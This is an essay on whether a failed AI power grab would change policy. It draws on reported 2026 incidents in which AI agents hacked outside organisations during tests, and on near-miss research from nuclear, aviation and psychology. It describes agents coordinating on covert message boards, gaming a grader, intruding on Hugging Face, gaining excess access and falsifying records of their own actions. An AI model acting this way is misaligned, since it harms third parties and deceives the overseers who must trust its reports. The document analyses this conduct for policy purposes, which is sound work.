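# Would a Failed AI Power Grab Change Policy? Evidence from Near Misses

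## What a failed AI power grab would be, and why some expect it to change policy

A failed AI power grab is an attempt by an AI system, stopped before it succeeds, to gain lasting control over resources or people against its overseers' wishes. No event on the public record fully fits that description, but people who work on the risks of AI have argued for years about how one would affect politics. Some expect it would frighten governments and companies into accepting limits on AI development that they now refuse. Others expect the fear to fade or to produce the wrong response.

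The dispute has become more concrete since the summer of 2026. Between July and September, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) disclosed or confirmed that their AI models had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. None of the break-ins was a bid for power, but one came closer than most people had expected so soon.

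### What counts as a power grab

Misuse by people differs from an AI power grab, even when an AI does most of the work. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which its model Claude carried out most of the operation, but human attackers had chosen the purpose and stood to gain. An ordinary malfunction also differs, because the system gains nothing from it. A program that wipes the wrong database, for example, goes against its owners' wishes without gaining any control over them.

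Laboratory demonstrations are harder to distinguish from real attempts, since the behaviour can look identical. Researchers set up scenarios to test whether a model will misbehave, and any people under threat in them are fictional. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, list models that attempted blackmail and others that tried to escape their servers, all in laboratory settings. They want to end the race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but they concede that a sceptic can attribute such results to contrived scenarios or role-play.

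Over-eagerness can also look like a power grab. An agent that seizes extra computers to finish a job its owners gave it has taken control of something, though the goal came from people. Whether that is a power grab depends on whether the agent was trying to keep the computers after the job.

### Near misses and warning shots

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger plain to people who can act on it, so whether an event counts as one depends on who sees it and how they interpret it. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that causes harm or alarm and moves an issue up the political agenda. A focusing event can still teach people nothing about a larger danger if public debate stays on the damage already done.

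OpenAI had a near miss in early July 2026 that alerted almost no one to the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent in training was using an improvised message board, and that agents were reaching the internet where the company had forbidden it. By 4 July the agents' traffic had knocked out the internal service that carried the messages. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The managers in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed, or did not see what it meant, so they treated the problem as an outage. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were inside another company's servers.

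### The break-ins of 2026

That other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Its own staff found the intrusion with the help of AI-based detection and made it public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, and says the company did not know whose model was behind it.

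The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own models were responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the agents. They connected the agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

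The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to see the full extent of their ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents carried out the attack to find the test's solutions. Five weeks later, that account needed correcting. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at roughly 1,200. OpenAI had intended to keep them all isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

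METR reads the logs as showing that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated grader would check how they had reached each answer. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so going into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

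METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the transcripts covered, and nearly all came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the activity in May and June and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR took no payment and wrote that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The terms also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, the question most relevant to a power grab.

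Other developers then looked at their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In three separate incidents, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three by then, and neither had noticed anything. The instructions told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. It had first called the events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model's conduct match what its developers intend). It now called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had explained away good evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly continued.

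Separately, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case. News of a breach by a Meta model came a day later. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the breach to a configuration error, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as the other companies' models had. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) says those hacks happened during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular is the contractor whose test environments were also involved in Anthropic's incidents.

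Anthropic's cases fall far short of a power grab. In each run, one copy of a model worked on the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goal beyond the task and no attempt to evade oversight.

The OpenAI agents are harder to classify. They divided up the work, and some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. A power grab would require all of these abilities, but the logs do not show that the agents wanted power. In the cases METR saw, their stated reason for tampering with records was always to deceive the automated grader rather than humans, and the purpose of the attack was to pass an examination. Oversight did little to end the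 attack. Many of the agents stopped because their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day.

OpenAI itself has called the episode a "warning shot", for the company and for the world. Who should answer for it is in dispute.

### The hopeful argument, step by step

People who expect a failed AI power grab to change policy seldom explain how it would lead to restraint. The process has at least seven steps, and each can fail in a different way.

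1. The event becomes known to people outside the organisation where it happened, including some with the power to act.
2. Those people read it as a sign of danger. They could instead take it as proof that the safeguards worked, or as one more oddity of a kind they have learned to live with. Sociologists call that second habit the normalisation of deviance: an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety limits because nothing bad has yet followed.
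3. They hold AI development responsible, and not a careless engineer, a contractor or a foreign hacker. Officials and firms will be working to keep responsibility for the failure away from themselves, which is known as blame avoidance.
4. Rules follow. This usually takes a policy window, a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political will coincide.
5. The rules restrain development, as opposed to adding paperwork to it.
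6. Rivals join, both the other companies and the other states.
7. The restraint lasts after the fright has worn off.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%. There may be more than one such event, which would improve the odds. With three independent events, the chance that at least one leads to lasting restraint is 1 − (1 − 0.21)³, or about 51%. These results are very sensitive to the starting figure. At 90% a step, a single event has a 48% chance of leading to lasting restraint, but at 70% the chance is only 8%.

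The steps are surely correlated, so multiplying their probabilities is sound only if each is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. People who estimate seven steps one at a time rarely manage this. If each step has an 80% chance on its own, the chance that all seven happen could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are connected.

Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be receptive, where each step has a 95% chance of success, or indifferent, where each has a 65% chance. Each step averages 80%, but the whole chain succeeds about 70% of the time in the receptive climate and 5% in the indifferent one. That averages to 37%, compared with 21% if the steps were independent. Correlation therefore raises the chance that a single event changes policy, but it makes further events less useful. If the first warning fails because nobody in power cares, the second will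 probably fail for the same reason. Three events in the same climate have a 56% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% if each had an independent 37% chance.

Some of the steps also conflict. A mild rule passes more easily than a strict one but restrains less, so a choice that helps the fourth step succeed can make the fifth fail. And an earlier event changes how people react to a later one, either by making them readier to take it seriously or by making it seem like old news.

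### Who is hopeful and who doubts

The most careful of those who hope a failed power grab would change policy urge people to prepare for such a warning shot now, and do not claim that restraint would follow by itself. They first argue that a warning shot is more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Developers retrain and replace their models every few months, so a model might attempt a power grab before it was capable of succeeding, because waiting could mean losing its current aims. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one could easily overrate its chances. The political half of the argument is that governments are bad at acting on forecasts and better at responding to failures that have already happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that much stronger action may one day be justified, but that it would require better evidence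 of an imminent and concrete danger. If decision-makers mean such statements, the right event could persuade them to act. Proponents argue that the response might be good or bad, and that drafting proposals and agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning could make a good one more likely.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most talk of warning shots gets the order of events wrong, because a disaster warns only people who already understand enough to see what it means. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty update, the families suspect murder, and by the time investigators find the true cause, most of the public has settled on some other explanation or lost interest. She gives her own experience as an example of a warning that worked. ChatGPT's fluency alarmed her so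 much that within months she left her job in another field and started PauseAI US, but she had already spent years thinking about what a talking computer would imply. An invented story and one person's biography are weak evidence, and Elmore is arguing for the kind of public campaigning she does. Her point still fits OpenAI's outage in early July fairly well, because the security staff lacked the background that would have made the event alarming.

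Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will come at all. They argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not bungle the attempt and leave time for a rescue. Any AI that fails is therefore a weaker one, and its developers can say that the solution is a smarter model or better defences. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies could learn much from the failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes down to the wiring and redesign the spacecraft, whereas AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic's experience partly supports this view. Its researchers searched its models' training history for the origin of the biased reasoning behind the worst of its incidents and found no definitive root cause, although newer models showed less of this bias.

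Yet the two authors concede that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people inside governments already wanted such a ban and were ready to use the occasion. Their precedent is the American officials who wanted to topple the government of Iraq before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and used those attacks to do it.

The fullest statement of the doubts came in August 2026 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, and which wants an immediate halt to frontier AI development. Its framework sets eight criteria for the event. The event has to be likely to happen, and early enough for a response to work. It has to be visceral and sudden, because people adjust to slow change without noticing, and unexpected enough to make them revise their beliefs. The public has to attribute it to AI and turn against further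 development, though the natural reaction may be to want more AI for protection. A response also has to be available, with a worked-out policy and well-placed people to argue for it.

MIRI applied all but the last of these to an AI-assisted pandemic, several military uses of AI and a cyberattack against critical infrastructure, and found that each fell short. A pandemic would be visceral enough, but people might never establish that AI played a part in it, and AI would help make the vaccines. A cyberattack would be easy to connect with AI, but it would also lead people to buy AI defences. MIRI concluded that there may well be no warning shot that brings an adequate response. Its grades are coarse and based on judgement, and it left rogue AI systems for later work.

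A failed power grab would probably be easier to attribute than MIRI's examples, since the developer's own logs would identify the culprit. It would probably also be less prone to backlash, since it would be hard to market an AI product as the solution to its own power grab. But it would have less visceral impact, because there may be no victims or footage if overseers stop the attempt in time.

### Five possible outcomes

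Policy responses to a failed power grab can be roughly ranked by how far they limit the danger at its source. The lowest is no change, which is likely if the event stays secret or people don't take it seriously. Next is a patch, which fixes the specific fault that was exposed but leaves the dangerous activity as it was. OpenAI's rebuilding of its broken service in July was a patch. Above that is preparedness, which means spending and planning to withstand a danger rather than limiting its cause. Hugging Face recommended this kind of response after the attack, when it advised other companies to have a capable AI model vetted and running on their own machines before an intruder arrives.

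Restraint by one actor goes further. A company or state limits what it builds and accepts that others may overtake it. Coordinated restraint goes furthest, with rivals limiting a dangerous activity together, each on condition that the others do so.

The order ranks outcomes only by how much they address the cause, and a good preparedness programme may well save more lives than a weak law. But preparedness can also add to the danger if the favoured defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. Restraint by one actor has a similar weakness, because it can hand the lead to the least worried rival. The hopeful argument therefore needs its sixth step, and a new law in one country, however strict, would not be enough to prove the argument right.

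## Would the people who can act find out?

Four audiences could learn of a failed power grab, and each could respond differently. The operator can stop the system and repair the fault. A regulator can order other operators to do the same. Rivals can check their own systems for the weakness, and they need to know about the danger before they have any reason to agree to hold back. The public can make politicians care about the danger, though it can't repair the fault itself.

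News of a near miss often reaches only one of these audiences. In nuclear weapons, nuclear power and aviation, it stopped at different points for different reasons.

### Bombs and false alarms

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that would have armed it in wartime. The public knew about the crash, which killed three of the crew, but the Air Force assured them that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. His memo became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the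 Freedom of Information Act.

The Soviet Union kept its own near miss quiet until the 1990s. On 26 September 1983, its warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Because of the secrecy, the American government did not know in 1983 that the Soviet warning system could report sunlight as missiles.

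The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 leaked much sooner. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet strike because someone had let data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and dismissed the warning within minutes, but by then fighters had taken off and the president's emergency command plane had left without him. The following June, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar set off two more alarms in four days. Newspapers reported all three alarms within days, and two senators investigated.

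In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American record to see whether organisations that handle very dangerous technology learn from their close calls. One school of researchers believed they do. Another believed that complex systems keep failing in ways their managers don't foresee, and Sagan found this view closer to the truth. Secrecy kept lessons inside the unit where the trouble had occurred. Officers risked blame for reporting a problem, so their reports tended to play problems down, and commanders could read a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. In one of his examples, from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a test tape for a missile launched from Cuba. Test data got into a live warning system again in 1979.

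Sagan's critics can fairly reply that engineers did fix things, though slowly. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site after the 1979 alarm. Sandia's engineers designed a system to keep stray electricity away from a bomb's detonators, but the first bomb with it entered service only in 1977, and in 1990 a panel of physicists told Congress that many weapons still lacked it. The change that went beyond engineering was the decision to stop keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The United States made it after bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium on other countries' territory, and these crashes could not be hidden. Engineers could apparently make fixes in secret, but secrecy kept the larger question of whether bombers should be carrying hydrogen bombs over North Carolina at all from most of the people who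 might have asked it.

### The valve at Davis-Besse

Nobody kept the Davis-Besse incident secret, but the warning still did not reach the people who could have acted on it. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at this Ohio reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators' gauge showed the water level rising because it measured a tank connected to the reactor, not the reactor itself, so they cut off the emergency water supply. They took about 20 minutes to find the open valve, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the fuel was not damaged.

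Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, sent an engineer named Joseph Kelly to investigate. In November 1977 he proposed clearer instructions for every plant with one of the company's reactors. A more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, took up the case in February 1978 and warned that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. His memo went to the department that dealt with customers. Staff there worried that leaving the emergency pumps on might cause a different problem and asked another group to settle the matter, but that group never properly answered.

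The regulator did little better. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, spent months pressing his superiors about Davis-Besse before he got a meeting with two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979. Six days later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running at nearly full power. The operators there had never heard Dunn's warning. They too cut back the emergency water, and about half of the core melted.

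At least one person at each of the operator, the manufacturer and the regulator had known about the fault for 18 months. The warning stalled with people who had other duties and no deadline for answering a memo. The early warnings at OpenAI in 2026 stalled in much the same way.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, when a controller cleared it for its approach. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, but controllers assumed pilots would stay higher until they had passed the hills. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

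Investigators found that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had recently started a programme in which crews could report such mistakes without punishment. Through it, United learned of the error and warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a national reporting programme that offered pilots limited immunity. Pilots were wary because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

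A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the event involved no crime or accident. NASA's analysts can telephone the pilot for details. They then remove the name and send back a stamped slip, which the pilot keeps as proof of the report. The FAA and the airlines learn about the mistake without finding out who made it. By the late 2010s, NASA received around 100,000 reports a year.

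The promise of immunity gave pilots a reason to report, and they had grounds to trust it because an independent agency, NASA, ran the system. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is. NASA can issue alerts but can't order anyone to act on them. The system would also be hard to copy for AI. A pilot's report is easy to make anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a competitor could often guess which of them had written a report.

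### What AI developers must report

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had them for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts convened at the governor's request, had recommended such reporting, mainly to track the effects of models already in use.

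SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
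- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition.

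Arnold and Llerena, writing within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, asked whether OpenAI had been obliged to report it. They thought one could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and noted that the test had been designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also found the law circular, because officials want reports so that they can judge whether an incident points to a larger danger, but a developer has to report only if that danger is already apparent.

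At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. METR's finding that agents had falsified records of their own actions came out more than two weeks later. The finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though they were apparently trying to deceive an automated grader. It doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

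Arnold and Llerena say a report under SB 53 also need contain little more than a date and a brief summary. The public cannot ask to see it. According to CalMatters (2025), reports go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and starting in 2027 the emergency office will publish a report on the incidents. The law gives rival developers no access to one another's reports, so an AI company in TWA's position would still depend on the goodwill of a company in United's.

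### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition is based mainly on harm that has happened and leaves out near misses.

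The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of AI. Article 73 of the Act gives providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the European AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds fixed deadlines for these models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

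OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report two other episodes, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* (2026). In one, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on the site, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, and that OpenAI acknowledged, a day after the researchers published, that it had never disclosed the episode publicly. In the other, independent researchers reported that agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt.

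It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law by staying silent, because the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI has since published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, and six reports on such behaviour it had seen over the previous six months.

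### Testing the criteria on real incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined which incidents better rules would catch. It drew up eight criteria, based on practice in public health, finance and other fields, and applied them to ten documented cases. Some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer losing control of a model, would call for immediate international action before anyone had been hurt. This was modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. Another criterion was meant to catch near misses.

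Under the criteria, five of the ten cases needed international action and two more needed an alert. One of these two was a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. It had done little harm, but it met the near-miss criterion. The other, in which an autonomous agent acted against its developers' intentions, was the closest of the ten to a power grab, yet it rated only an alert. An alleged ricin poisoning plot met none of the thresholds for action, although Gomez and colleagues had labelled it a near miss. So even rules written with near misses in mind missed one. Ten hand-picked cases can reveal gaps in a set of rules but can't show how often those gaps would matter, and the team tested its own criteria, not existing laws.

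They do identify two weaknesses in those laws that bear on the events of 2026. SB 53 does not require the theft of a frontier model's weights to be reported until somebody is hurt, when it may be too late to contain it. The law's test also applies to each incident separately. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures with the same cause. A similar rule for AI might have led OpenAI to connect the separate signs of trouble before the agents reached Hugging Face, if its staff had recognised the common cause.

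Broader definitions would help only with incidents that a developer notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, now wants California to require monitoring while models are still in training or testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lawmakers can easily overlook models in testing. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write down why a model is safe and report within 24 hours any event that weakens that argument. This would cover near misses very well, but the proposal limits the duty to models already released to the public, which would have excluded the unreleased model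 in the Hugging Face attack.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

An AI that tried to take lasting control would probably have to deceive its developer, so California's clause on deception might well apply. But the developer would have to notice the attempt and then decide that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, when admitting this would badly hurt the company. California offers developers nothing like the immunity that pilots get. If the developer did report the attempt, a state emergency office would know within 15 days, but rivals and the public might not find out for months.

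The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim was outside OpenAI and willing to speak. An attempt that never left the developer's own computers would have no outside victim to report it. The public knows about the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

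## How people judge a disaster that did not happen

A failed power grab would serve as a warning only if the people who heard about it saw it as a sign of danger. This is the second step of the hopeful argument, but many of them might just feel relieved. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, business-school researchers at Georgetown University, have run experiments on how people react when only luck has prevented a disaster. They have mostly found that people take the lucky outcome as a sign that the situation was safe.

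### The lucky manager

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked people to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to success in one version, failure in another, and a failure avoided only by luck in the third. Managers control their decisions but not their luck, so the lucky manager deserved no more credit than the one whose mission failed.

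Participants gave the lucky manager about the same ratings as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed significantly differently from both. This was true of NASA employees and contractors as well as students. Dillon and Tinsley worried that when nobody holds a manager to account for a near miss, neither the manager nor the organisation learns from it.

They then tested whether a near miss also changes what people do. Participants ran the daily operations of a rover and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

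Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's research felt less at risk and acted on that feeling, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers therefore concluded that Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability to take account of new evidence, did not explain the behaviour well. A careful person might update in this way after equipment survived rough treatment, because it may be sturdier than the figures suggested. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that people calculate probabilities by following rules but get their sense of danger from associations, so the two can differ. If so, an expert panel that published a higher risk estimate after a failed power grab might persuade people of the number without changing what they did.

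### Storms that missed

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied responses to natural disasters, a hazard familiar to ordinary people. They recruited members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, participants first chose how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss bought less than the others, and some bought none. Participants then considered whether to leave home before a hurricane, and those who had previously escaped by chance were less willing to go. The specialists made the same mistake as the public, even though the information given to both groups indicated a high risk.

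A year later the team found that the effect goes away when people see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used three settings: a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and a deep-water oil well. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur became complacent, underestimating the danger and taking more risks afterwards.

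Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes between resilient and vulnerable near misses. A near miss is resilient if the escape seems to show that the system can withstand the danger, and vulnerable if it seems to show how exposed the system was. People can interpret the same event either way. If some trees happen to stop a mudslide from hitting a house, the owner may decide that the house is in a safe place, or may notice that only the trees saved it. People are more likely to reach the alarming interpretation when they can see damage nearby than when the escape leaves no trace.

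It is less clear how much good the alarming interpretation does. Dillon reports that people who see vulnerability in a near miss take more precautions than people who see resilience, but the near miss has already made the second group complacent. Peter Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that people who hear of a near miss that reveals vulnerability are only about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss at all. Dillon and Tinsley found the same pattern in a later hurricane experiment. Reading about a harmless near miss made participants more optimistic, and they took fewer precautions than those who read about a damaging near miss or none at all.

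That is a serious problem for the hopeful argument, which depends on a failed power grab making people more cautious than before. In these experiments, even a well-described near miss mostly returned people to their original level of caution.

Sandman makes an exception for near misses that are really frightening. One of his first assignments was Three Mile Island, where little radiation escaped and nobody died. The public saw it as a serious accident, while people in the nuclear industry saw it as proof that their plants were safe. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss.

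### When money or jobs are at stake

In most of these experiments, people imagined a situation, and their choices had no real consequences. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) used real money. In a laboratory in Essen, Germany, 160 people bought and sold insurance against losses on a roulette wheel. The wheel had 18 fields, one of which cost any uninsured player 18 units of the experiment's currency. The researchers counted a stop on either of the two fields beside it as a near miss. Participants played 18 rounds and took home about €20 on average.

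Some participants privately stated what the insurance was worth to them, and near misses made no significant difference to their answers. Others traded in a market, and there near misses made people more careful, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley had found. The average offer across the whole experiment was 2.2 units, and buyers raised their offers by about 0.26 units after a near miss. Heinrich and his co-authors think traders were partly guessing how others would react, though seeing others' offers may also have influenced them.

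Players in the roulette experiment had money at stake, but they knew the exact odds, so a near miss gave them no information and a sensible player would have ignored it. People facing a real hazard seldom know the odds. The direction of the miss may also matter. Heinrich and colleagues cite an earlier roulette experiment in which players became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just past it.

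Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches, whose jobs depend on their choices, were more likely to change their strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, which draws on the same data from more than 20,000 games, they were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up. Meier, Flepp and Franck confirmed the pattern in *Replication*. The result of a close game should hardly affect a coach's plans, because a team that wins by a point has played about as well as one that loses by a point. Nobody is in danger in a basketball game, but coaches evidently treat a lucky escape as a reason to leave things alone, much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did.

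In the four experiments of *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021), participants who were thinking abstractly judged a manager who had avoided failure by luck more harshly than those who were thinking about concrete details. The paper's explanation is that details distract people from the base rate, meaning how often such decisions go wrong. A vivid account of how engineers caught a rogue model could therefore be a poor way to get people thinking about how often models might try to seize power.

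Some evidence also suggests that close calls make people more careful, or at least no less careful. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, included 106 who had had a close call on a farm in the previous year. Between 78% and 91% of them, depending on the type of risk, were in the group that rated the danger as higher. A survey can't establish that the close calls caused the worry, because students who do the most dangerous work have more close calls and also more to worry about. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

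*Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes earlier research on northern California residents who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage. When officials warned of aftershocks, these residents tended to assume that they would come through those as well.

Airlines should be the industry most likely to learn from near misses, because they have a reporting system that pilots trust. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined whether American carriers became safer after different kinds of event. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when the signs of a major risk were obvious. They also paid more attention to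 risks that had already caused accidents than to ones that might cause accidents in future. Peter Madsen, the lead researcher, said airlines took near misses more seriously than any other industry, but that ones they considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

This is discouraging for AI. Unlike crash investigators, people investigating a failed power grab would have no similar past disaster to compare it with, so they would have to argue from what might have happened.

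### What one failed attempt should teach

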